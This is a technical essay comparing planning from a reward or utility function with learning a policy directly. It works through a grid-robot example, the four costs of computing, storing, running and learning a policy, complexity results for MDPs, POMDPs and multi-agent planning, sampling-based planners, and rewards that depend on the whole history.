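# Planning from a utility function compared with learning a policy directly: computing cost and ease of learning

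## A utility function to maximise or a policy to follow

In economics, robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A designer can specify an agent's behaviour in two ways. One is to write a utility function, which scores outcomes, and leave a planning program to work out the actions. The other is to specify a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Working robots use both methods, separately or in combination. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes a spectrum from pipelines with separate modules for perception, planning and control to single learned models that map sensor readings directly to actions.

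People who compare the two approaches often ask which is more tractable. Tractability depends on several different resources, and an agent that needs little of one can need a prohibitive amount of another. A precise model and a small example help to keep these requirements separate.

### The basic model

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and action $a$, and a reward function $R(s)$ that scores single steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a function $\pi(s)$ that returns an action, or $\pi(a \mid s)$ if it returns a probability for each action.

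The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the agent plans. The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it can expect from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ below 1 the sum stays finite even over an infinite horizon. Oh, in the lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the condition that an optimal policy meets in that case:

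$$\pi^*(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\Big[R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the score for taking action $a$ now and acting optimally from then on. Planning means computing actions from $R$ and $P$.

A utility function is more general than a reward function because it scores whole histories, and a sum of rewards is one special case. For example, scores attached to single cells of a map cannot express the aim "reach the far side without crossing your own track", because the value of a step depends on all the earlier steps.

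An agent can also learn either a policy or a reward function from recorded behaviour. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to recorded pairs of situation and action $(s_i, a_i)$ by ordinary supervised learning, usually by choosing the $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$. It needs no reward function and no model of the environment. Martin's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* list its known weakness as drift, in which a small error takes the agent into a situation that the recordings do not contain, where another error is more likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. The learner looks for an $R$ under which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ satisfies, exactly or nearly, $V^{\pi_E}(s) \geq V^{\pi}(s)$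 for every other policy $\pi$ and every state $s$. There are always many reward functions that satisfy this condition, including the one that is zero everywhere. The learner still has to plan with the inferred reward function in order to act.

### A robot in a grid

For example, suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right in a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one of which is the goal. The reward is 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere, and the run ends when the robot reaches the goal.

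Identifying the goal among 10,000 cells takes 14 bits, since $\log_2 10{,}000$ is about 13.3. A table of the best move for every cell takes 2 bits per cell, or 20,000 bits. By this count, the reward function is over 1,400 times smaller than the policy. The 2024 paper *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* relies on a similar intuition when it treats a reward function as simple if only a few states or transitions need a reward.

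But a policy can also be written as a rule, which can be much shorter than a table. On an open grid, the rule "move along the row until you are in the goal's column, then along the column" is optimal from every cell, and it takes a line or two of code plus the same 14 bits.

To plan, the robot needs a transition model as well as the 14 bits that specify the goal. This model is trivial for an open grid but not for a maze. A map recording whether there is a wall on each of the 19,800 borders between neighbouring cells takes 19,800 bits. The goal and map together take 19,814 bits, only slightly less than the policy table. Planning saves space when the goal changes, because a new goal takes only another 14 bits, while the policy table has to be rebuilt. Storing tables for all 10,000 possible goals would take 200 million bits.

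The instruction "plan a route to this cell on this map" is itself a description of the optimal policy. In general, if there is no limit on the time taken to compute an action, the shortest description of an optimal policy can't be much longer than the reward function, the model and the planning program combined. A policy is therefore large compared with its reward function only if the model or planner is large, or if the policy must produce actions quickly.

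*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a policy's complexity differently, as the information that the state carries about the action. It estimates this as the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the overall frequency of the action. With four actions, this cannot exceed 2 bits per decision, however many cells the grid has. In experiments on two small benchmark worlds, Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking, agents received more reward as this quantity rose. It measures how closely behaviour tracks the situation and indicates little about storage, since a robot with a very short program can score near the maximum.

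*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) looks instead at the regions into which an optimal policy divides the state space. Under its regularity conditions, the complexity of this division grows at most linearly with the number of actions, while the complexity of the value function may keep growing with the state space. In the open grid, for example, the rule above creates four regions, one for each move, while the distance to a goal in the corner takes 199 different values. In a maze, the best move can change from one cell to the next, so the policy no longer divides the space into such simple regions.

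### Four costs

An agent's designer may have to compute a policy in advance. This takes little computation in the grid, because a search that spreads outward from the goal visits each cell once and fills in the table as it goes. Many larger problems take a lot of computation.

Deciding at run time requires separate computation. A robot with a table looks up one entry per move, while a robot with only a goal and a map has to search before it can set off, and again whenever something unexpected happens. How much this matters depends on how often the robot must decide. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, the trajectory planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller about 200 times, which leaves the controller about 5 milliseconds per decision.

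The representation also has to fit in memory, whether it is a table, a formula or a neural network. The relevant measure is representation size, the size of the smallest circuit, network or table that computes the function. In the grid example, this size depended heavily on which of these forms was allowed.

Finally, learning requires both examples and computation. Suppose the robot's designer has only recordings of people steering to the goal. A learner that fills in a table cell by cell needs at least one move from each of 10,000 cells. A learner that assumes a single goal in an open grid has only 10,000 candidates to choose between, and one complete run to the goal identifies the right one. This is true whether the learner describes its candidates as reward functions ("cell 4,217 is worth 1") or as policies ("head for cell 4,217"). It needs fewer examples because of its assumption, so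 a fair comparison between learning a reward and learning a policy has to give both learners assumptions of comparable strength.

Theorists of artificial intelligence recognised early that a correct specification can be useless in practice if it takes too long to compute. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to its next action, from the agent program that implements it on a real machine. They note that a chess program that searches the whole game will choose the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. They propose judging a program by how well it performs on the machine that runs it.

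*The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 1989) combines run-time delay, memory and the quality of decisions in one formula. Its agent uses $m$ yes-or-no pieces of evidence about a hypothesis to decide whether to act, for instance whether to treat a patient. Each piece has a weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the pieces are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, their weights add up, and the best decision is to act when the sum exceeds a threshold set by the utilities and the prior odds.

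The agent can *compute*, which means storing the weights and adding them up when a case arrives. Or it can *compile*. Then the designer picks $n$ of the $m$ pieces of evidence, works out the right decision for each of their $2^n$ combinations beforehand, and stores the answers. With the constants gathered together, the net values of the two designs are

$$\text{compute: } r\,(EV_m - c_1 m) - k m \qquad\quad \text{compile: } r\,(EV_n - c_2 n) - k\,2^{n}$$

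Here $EV$ is the expected value of the decisions in a single case, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the penalties for delay per piece of evidence (with $c_2$ the smaller), $k$ is the penalty for memory use, and $r$ converts the value of one case into the value of all cases over the system's life. Compiling saves time but loses some decision quality because it ignores part of the evidence, and the memory it needs doubles with each piece of evidence added.

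The memory the table needs depends on the domain. Where a few pieces of evidence are strong, a table covering about 16 pieces has 65,536 entries and loses less than 1% of the expected value. Where all the evidence is weak, Heckerman and colleagues needed about 50 pieces to do as well, which takes $2^{50}$ bits, or about 140 terabytes. They invented the distributions of evidence behind these figures for illustration, and said that they still had to look at data from actual domains. They also considered trees that check a further piece of evidence only on some branches, which can avoid storing every combination.

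The formula omits the work of filling the table and the data needed to learn the weights, so it covers two of the four costs. The comparison is also slightly odd, because the "compute" design, with its $m$ weights and a threshold, maps observations to an action and is therefore itself a policy, and a very compact one. The comparison is really between a formula and a table, as it was for the open grid.

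### Forms in between

In *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, Stuart Russell (1989) treats the choice between a utility function and a policy as a matter of degree. He classifies an agent's knowledge by how it relates to the aim of acting successfully, from fully declarative to fully compiled. Declarative knowledge covers how the world is, what actions do and how much outcomes are worth, while compiled knowledge specifies what to do. Compilation turns declarative knowledge into compiled knowledge, which makes the agent more efficient and keeps its behaviour the same or approximately the same.

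Two forms between the ends matter most in practice. With action values, the agent stores a score for each action in each situation and picks the highest; it no longer needs a model of what its actions lead to. With goals, it still plans, but it looks for any course that reaches a stated condition and does not weigh the utilities of different outcomes against each other. State values, the $V^*$ of the equation above, are a further halfway house, since the agent then has to look only one step ahead. For the robot in a walled grid, where the shortest path may wind through thousands of cells and a step count can therefore take 14 bits, the options look like this:

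| What the robot stores | Size | Work for each move |
|---|---|---|
| Goal cell and map | 19,814 bits | Search for a path, unless an earlier plan still holds |
| Steps to the goal from every cell, and map | 159,800 bits | Compare the neighbouring cells |
| Steps to the goal after every action in every cell | 560,000 bits | Compare four numbers |
| Best action in every cell | 20,000 bits | Look up one entry |

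Work per move falls from top to bottom, but storage rises and then falls again. The table of action values is 28 times the size of the policy table because it also records how much worse each action is than the best one. A learner that has to estimate all those numbers estimates more than it needs in order to act, although the extra information is useful if, say, the best action is unavailable.

An agent can use more than one form. In *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures*, Ogasawara and Russell (1993) gave their agent RALPH-MEA four implementations of the agent function, each with a different kind of knowledge, speed and correctness. They tried it on examples from the control of an autonomous underwater vehicle. The agent estimated whether further planning was worth more than carrying out its current plan. Furcy (1999), in a summary of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*,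 describes a similar arrangement in which rough rules fire at once as defaults and more exact rules override them if there is time.

### The claim for reward functions

The best-known argument for learning rewards comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper that set out IRL as a problem in MDPs. They call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Alexander, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018). Teaching slides from McGill University (2024) list a version of this claim as a presupposition of the method, and it seems right to treat it as an assumption to test.

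"Succinct" is a claim about storage, while "robust" and "transferable" are claims about what still holds after the environment or the agent changes. If someone moves a wall, or gives the task to a robot that can also move diagonally, the goal cell stays the same, but many entries in the policy table become wrong or wasteful. The grid supports the claim on this point, although the planner needs an up-to-date map to benefit. The three words don't cover how much computation it takes to get actions from the reward function, or how many demonstrations it takes to find that function.

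The grid is also an easy case. Ng and Russell used a similar one with a single rewarded state. As The Gradient explains, their algorithm penalises the total size of the rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in nearly every state. It will therefore tend to find a sparse reward function where one exists, but a demonstration on a task with one goal cannot show whether most behaviour worth copying has such a function.

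### How theorists grade difficulty

Results on computing requirements use terms from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. The classes below contain yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a policy with value at least $v$?"

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether the robot can visit 50 listed cells within 400 moves, since a proposed route is easy to check even though finding one may be difficult. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm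 can solve in at most exponential time, where the number of steps is bounded by 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length.

Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so the hardest problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nearly all theorists believe that P is also smaller than NP and PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, so that a fast algorithm for the hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. The translation must normally run in polynomial time. For P, where that would be no restriction, the translation may use only a logarithmic amount of working memory. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it.

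The theoretical difficulty of planning depends partly on how the input describes the world. If the input is a list of the robot's 10,000 cells, an algorithm that visits each cell once takes time proportional to the length of the input. A factored MDP instead describes the world by variables and local rules, and its number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 yes-or-no variables, there are already about $10^{15}$ states. Visiting every state once then takes time exponential in the length of the input.

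Hardness results also describe the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm solves every instance, if the usual beliefs about complexity classes are right, but not how often the hard instances occur. Theorems on the number of examples needed have a similar limit, because they rely on assumptions about the learner's candidates and the expert that may not hold for real data. Experiments in mazes and board games fill part of the gap, because the experimenter knows the true reward function and can give two learners identical data. With records of what people do in chess, in traffic or at home, nobody knows the true reward function, or whether there is one, so researchers can only score predictions of the next choice. Language models allow a comparison at much larger scale, between a reward model trained on human judgements and a policy fitted directly to the same judgements. Examples are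 easiest to collect for the behaviour of AI systems, because a researcher with access to a system can usually generate more.

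## The cost of computing an optimal policy from a reward function

A planner that starts from a reward function usually looks for the optimal state values $V^*$, since an agent that has them needs to look only one step ahead. The values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')\Big]$$

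Because $V^*$ appears on both sides, the planner can't simply read off the answer. Value iteration, the simplest way to solve the equation, treats it as a rule for improving a guess. It starts with $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state and then repeats

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_k(s')\Big]$$

A sweep is one pass over all the states. After $k$ sweeps, $V_k(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from $k$ steps starting in $s$, so a task with horizon $H$ takes $H$ sweeps. With an infinite horizon and $\gamma$ below 1, each sweep reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, because the update averages the old errors and multiplies them by $\gamma$.

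In the open grid of 10,000 cells, the first sweep puts a 1 in the goal cell and leaves 0 everywhere else. The second gives the goal's neighbours the value $\gamma$, the third gives their neighbours $\gamma^2$, and so on. If the goal is in a corner, the farthest cell is 198 steps away and the table is complete after 199 sweeps. Each sweep looks up the result of 4 moves from each of the 10,000 cells, so the computation takes about 8 million look-ups. The search that spreads outward from the goal takes about 40,000.

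The outward search works because each move has only one possible result. If the wheels can slip, a move might go the intended way with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. The values of neighbouring cells then depend on each other, so no order of visiting the cells gives every cell its final value in a single visit. Value iteration still works, and each sweep takes 120,000 multiplications. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an initial error of at most 1, it needs 688 sweeps to bring the error below 0.001. That is about 83 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

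### When the states fit in a list

The slipping robot is typical of MDPs whose states a planner can list one by one. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that computing an optimal policy for such MDPs is P-complete, whether the agent maximises reward over a finite horizon, discounted reward or average reward. Polynomial-time algorithms therefore exist, but spreading the work over many processors probably can't speed up the computation dramatically. If the result of every action is certain, though, parallel computers can solve all three versions very fast.

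Another method, policy iteration, starts from any policy, computes its value in every state by solving a set of linear equations, switches each state to the action that now looks best, and repeats until no state switches. *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (Ye, 2011) proves that this method runs in strongly polynomial time if the discount rate is fixed, which means that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities and rewards have. The discount rate also affects value iteration. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the slipping robot's planner needs 6,905 sweeps, ten times as many as before.

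Polynomial bounds can be very loose. *The Simplex Method is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* gives a bound of $O(n^3 m^2 \log^2 n)$ iterations for $n$ states and $m$ actions when each action has only one possible result, whatever the discount factor. For the grid, $n^3$ alone is $10^{12}$, yet an outward search finishes after 40,000 look-ups. A problem can also be solvable in polynomial time and still be too large to solve in practice. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, argued that MDPs are efficiently solvable in theory but that researchers still had to find practical algorithms for large ones.

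### Short descriptions of very large worlds

All these bounds depend on the number of states, so they are of little use for factored MDPs, which can have enormously many states. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives the example of building a sand castle. Two yes-or-no variables record whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt may destroy the moat. A small decision tree for each action and variable is enough to describe these effects.

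Forty such variables give about $10^{12}$ states. With 4 actions and a billion look-ups per second, a single sweep of value iteration takes more than an hour, even if each action has only one possible result. With 80 variables, a sweep takes about 150 million years, although the description is only about twice as long.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. Littman and colleagues, citing their earlier work, report that planning in factored MDPs is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the plan is limited to a polynomial number of steps.

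Rintanen (2001), in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, proves the exponential result for agents that maximise average reward. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns changing the truth values of their own variables, and the first to make a given formula true wins. In the worst case, deciding whether the first player can force a win takes time exponential in the length of the game's description. Rintanen turns the game into a factored MDP by choosing the second player's moves at random. The agent earns 1 per step until the second player wins, and nothing after that. Random play will eventually produce any sequence of replies that beats the agent's policy, so the agent can average a reward of 1 only if it has a winning strategy. A planner for factored MDPs must therefore be able to solve any game of this kind.

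Looking only for short plans makes the problem easier, but it can still be hard. Littman and colleagues studied fixed sequences of actions, which don't adapt to what happens along the way. Deciding whether one such sequence reaches the goal with more than a given probability is complete for PP, a class of problems about counting outcomes that contains NP. A planner can estimate that probability by simulating the sequence many times, so the hard cases are those where the probability is very close to the threshold. Deciding whether any sequence exceeds that threshold is harder, because the planner must search as well as count, but it still takes only a polynomial amount of memory. However, a plan that reacts to events will often do better than any fixed sequence.

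### Hidden information

So far the agent has known the state exactly. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), it instead receives an observation that depends, possibly randomly, on the state, and its policy maps the sequence of observations so far to an action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, even if the states are few enough to list. They also proved that this problem is NP-complete if the agent receives no observations.

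Turning satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, into a planning problem shows why. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula satisfies every clause, where the clauses are conditions such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or $x_3$". In the planning problem, one clause is chosen at random at the start and hidden from the agent. The agent then sets the variables one after another. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if its settings satisfy the hidden clause, and 0 otherwise.

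If the agent could see the clause, it would need to set only one variable correctly. Because it can't, it must choose settings that satisfy all the clauses at once. If such settings exist, the agent can guarantee a reward of 1. If they don't, any settings fail at least one of the $m$ clauses, so the expected reward is at most $1 - 1/m$. A planner that can distinguish these two cases therefore solves the satisfiability problem.

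With 50 variables and 200 clauses, the world needs only a little over 10,000 states, about as many as the grid has cells. The states have to record which clause was chosen at random, which variable comes next, and whether the agent has already satisfied the clause. But the blind agent has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, plans to choose from.

The problem's difficulty rises from NP to PSPACE if a coin toss sets every other variable and the agent sees each result before setting the next one. The agent is then certain of the reward only if its choices satisfy every clause however the coins land. Deciding whether any policy can guarantee this is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

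A planner can turn a POMDP back into an ordinary MDP by treating the agent's belief, a probability for each possible state, as the new state. It can then use value iteration or any other method for MDPs, but there may be too many beliefs for this to be practical. In the example, a belief amounts to a list of the clauses the agent has satisfied so far, and the number of such lists can double with every variable the agent sets. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, most likely, no polynomial-time program with polynomial memory can carry out an optimal policy for every POMDP, even after unlimited computation in advance, so computing the policy beforehand does not solve the problem in general.

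Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that POMDP planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no program, however long it runs, can always determine correctly whether some policy for a given POMDP exceeds a target value. The proof uses simple machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No program can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability, and an agent that acts without observations is in effect choosing such a string.

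The result holds with and without discounting. With discounting, a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimal value by ignoring rewards beyond a distant enough point, but it can't always determine exactly how the optimal value compares with a target. Without discounting, it can't always get a good approximation either. Limiting the policy's memory can make the problem decidable. Rintanen shows that for factored POMDPs with average rewards, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether a good enough policy of polynomial size exists, although the question is undecidable when policy size is unlimited.

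### Several agents that see different things

Suppose two robots work for the same reward, but each sees only its own surroundings and can't tell the other what it sees. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. In a NEXP problem, a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long, and an algorithm can check it in exponential time. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this planning problem. The result holds with only two agents, and even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state.

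The proof by Bernstein and colleagues starts from the problem of deciding whether a square board can be covered with given types of tile so that all neighbouring tiles match. The board's side length is written in binary, so about 20 digits are enough to describe a board with $10^{12}$ squares. In the planning problem, two agents are each given a randomly chosen square and name a tile for it. The team loses reward if the agents name different tiles for the same square or mismatched tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of avoiding losses only if both answer from the same complete, correct tiling, which the planner has to find beforehand.

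The world has too few states to store both squares, so each agent has to repeat its square bit by bit without knowing which single bit is checked. This keeps the planning problem small, even though the joint policy has to cover the whole board.

The number of possible policies also indicates the difficulty. With 2 actions, 2 observations and 10 steps, an agent can face 1,023 different observation sequences, including the empty one at the start, so it has $2^{1023}$, or about $10^{308}$, possible policies. An agent acting alone has just as many, but a planner can work out its best action separately for each belief. With two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other would do after every sequence it might have seen, so the planner can't divide up the problem this way.

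### Sampling instead of listing states

A planner can also wait until the agent is in a particular state and plan from there. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) showed in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that the time this takes need not depend on the number of states. Their planner uses a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state, so it doesn't need a table of probabilities.

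From the present state, the planner tries each of the $k$ actions $C$ times in the simulator. It does the same from every state that this produces, and continues to a depth of $H$ steps, where it assigns the value 0. Then it works back up the tree, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action in each state:

$$\hat{Q}_h(s,a) = R(s) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat{V}_{h-1}(s'_i), \qquad \hat{V}_h(s) = \max_a \hat{Q}_h(s,a), \qquad \hat{V}_0(s) = 0$$

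The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and the planner starts again from the next state. The method works in huge or even infinite state spaces because a moderate number of samples gives a good estimate of the next states' average value, without requiring the probability of each one.

This requires a tree with about $(kC)^H$ branches. With $k = 4$ actions, $C = 10$ samples per action and a depth of $H = 10$, that is $40^{10}$, or about $10^{16}$ simulator calls. At a billion calls per second, each move would take about four months. A depth of 10 may also be too shallow. If the robot is 50 cells from its goal, every reward in a tree of depth 10 is zero, and a tree of depth 50 needs about $10^{80}$ calls. Value iteration solved the same grid in a second because its work grows only in proportion to the horizon, although it also grows with the number of states.

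The guarantee that Kearns and colleagues prove requires much larger numbers still. With 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can have a value above 10. Under their formulas, coming within 0.1 of the best policy's value requires a depth of 101 and nearly $10^{13}$ samples per action. Nobody could run the algorithm with those settings. The theorem is important because its bound does not depend on the number of states.

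Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth in computation with the horizon. Suppose an agent moves through a tree, going left or right at each of $H$ steps, and the only reward is at one randomly chosen leaf. The simulator doesn't reveal where the reward is until the planner reaches that leaf, so the planner must try a large share of the $2^H$ leaves, of which there are about a billion when $H = 30$.

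Later planners are designed to use samples more efficiently. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes one that samples promising actions more often and another that uses bounds on the values to skip branches that can't affect the decision. For continuous problems, *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) proposes a planner that samples one layer of states per step and shares it across all branches, instead of growing a separate subtree from every state.

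### Enough data but too much computation

The planner in the tree with one rewarded leaf lacks information, but a planner can also have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it in a reasonable time. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a kind of MDP that looks easy. There are only two or three actions, and transitions are deterministic. The learner can compute $d$ numbers, called features, for each state and for each state-action pair. The optimal state values and action values are weighted sums of their respective features, with the same weights for both, so the learner only has to find $d$ weights.

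Earlier researchers had shown that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with $d$ and doesn't depend on the number of states. Roughly, a learner can keep all the weights that fit what it has seen, act on the most promising ones, and rule out many candidates whenever the result is worse than expected. But finding the most promising weights at each stage may require a very long search, and the known algorithms took time exponential in either $d$ or the horizon.

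Kane and colleagues showed that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the optimal value unless NP equals RP. RP is the class of problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it with at least a fixed probability. Most theorists expect NP to be larger than RP.

The proof again uses satisfiability, this time with three variables per clause and at most one solution. Each state is a complete setting of the variables. The agent sees one clause that the current setting fails to satisfy and must flip one of its three variables. At least one of those flips brings it closer to the solution, because the solution must differ from the current setting somewhere in that clause, but the agent doesn't know which. It gets a large reward if it reaches the solution. If time runs out first, it gets a reward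 with such a tiny probability that a polynomial-time learner will almost certainly never see one. A learner that finds a good policy quickly has therefore solved the formula quickly. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) later strengthened the bound to exponential time in the number of features and the horizon, assuming that satisfiability itself takes exponential time, even for randomised algorithms.

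In these worlds, the optimal policy is small and quick to run. An agent with the right weights multiplies them by the features of each action and picks the action with the highest total. Only computing the weights from the rewards is difficult. A designer who is given the weights, or a record of an agent that already acts well, avoids that computation, but somebody or something must have found the good behaviour first.

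### Worst cases and useful structure

The standard reply to these results is that they describe worst cases, and that real problems are rarely disguised logic puzzles. This is partly right. Programs have learned to play games with far too many positions to list, although training them took a lot of computation. Kane and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games that trained on 5,000 specialised processors for 13 days, and OpenAI Five, a team of programs for the video game Dota 2 that trained on 128,000 processor cores for 180 days. The success of these programs shows that a huge state space alone doesn't prevent good play.

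Some kinds of structure make planning easier. If the results of actions are certain, the planner needs to try each action only once in each state. With 4 actions and a depth of 10, this shrinks the sampling tree from $10^{16}$ branches to about a million. Planning is also easier when different paths lead to the same states. On the grid, a robot can reach at most 221 cells within 10 steps, so a planner that merges repeated states needs only about 2,200 entries for the whole tree. Kearns and colleagues point out that a planner with a rough estimate of the value function can use it in place of the zeros at the bottom of the tree and search less deeply.

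Independence between parts of the world can reduce computation even more. Suppose 40 yes-or-no variables fall into four groups of 10 that don't affect each other, each with its own actions and share of the reward. The planner can then solve four problems with 1,024 states each instead of one with $10^{12}$. *Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, surveys structural assumptions of this kind. In practice, groups are seldom fully independent, since they may need the same battery or the same hour, and the reduction then depends on how weak the links are.

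For teams of agents, how hard it is to plan depends largely on how often they communicate. Bernstein and colleagues mention an algorithm that is tractable if the agents share what they know at every step, even if the information arrives one step late. Another algorithm handles agents that share only every $K$ steps, but its state space grows doubly exponentially with $K$.

A designer can also look for the best policy within a limited class, such as policies that choose an action from a weighted sum of features, rather than the best policy overall. Kearns and colleagues report from related work that if the class isn't too complex, a planner can find a near-best policy in it in time that doesn't depend on the number of states. If the policy changes smoothly with the weights, the planner can improve it step by step, and the computation for each improvement grows only linearly with the horizon.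 The result can be good only if the class contains a good policy, and step-by-step improvement may stop at a policy that is better only than similar ones.

But structure that makes a problem easy to describe may not make it easy to solve. The worlds that Kane and colleagues study are still hard to solve, even though they have deterministic transitions, few actions and values that depend on only $d$ weights. Kane and colleagues mention that efficient algorithms exist if we also assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the features too, that rewards contain no randomness, or that the best action in each state beats the next best by a clear margin.

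## Planning when utility depends on the whole history

The planners described so far maximise a sum of rewards for single steps, but some aims do not fit this form. Suppose a robot passes through a kitchen and then a pantry, and its owner wants it to take milk from exactly one of them. If the state records only which room the robot is in, the reward function can assign one number to taking milk in the kitchen, another to leaving it there, and two more to the same actions in the pantry. The value of each policy is the sum of one kitchen number and one (discounted) pantry number, so

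$$V(\text{take, leave}) + V(\text{leave, take}) = V(\text{take, take}) + V(\text{leave, leave})$$

because both sides add up the same four numbers. The two policies that the owner wants therefore can't both have a higher value than the two that the owner doesn't want.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They prove that each type includes tasks that no reward function on present states and actions can express. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, in nearly every setting they tried some of the sets were inexpressible. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds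 exact conditions for when such reward functions can express some aims that involve several objectives or an attitude to risk.

One of their results bears on the claim that reward functions transfer between environments. A task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may therefore be unable to write the reward function in advance.

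This definition of a task is strict, though, since many owners would be happy with either acceptable policy, and it is easy to write a reward function that makes "take milk in the kitchen, leave it in the pantry" optimal. The problem is more serious when chance is involved. Suppose each room independently has milk with probability 1/2, and the robot sees only the room it is in. No policy without memory has more than a 1/2 chance of ending with exactly one bottle. A robot that remembers whether it already has milk can succeed with probability 3/4, failing only when both rooms are empty.

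### Adding memory to the state

The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the current state. If the state records whether the robot is carrying milk, an ordinary reward function can express the owner's aim. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample of their own with a simple procedure for constructing states.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) automated this step in *Rewarding Behaviors*. The designer writes the aim as a logical formula about the past, such as "coffee arrives now, and someone asked for it two steps ago". The algorithm works out what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now, and repeats this until it has a list of all the facts that might matter. It then follows the possible transitions forward from each initial state, labelling each state it reaches with the facts that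 hold there. The coffee example has four basic states, depending on whether there is a request now and whether coffee arrives now. Each of the two states without a delivery needs two versions, because the only past fact that matters is whether there was a request one step ago. Each of the two states with a delivery needs four, because a request two steps ago matters as well. The expanded MDP has 12 states, and any ordinary planner can solve it.

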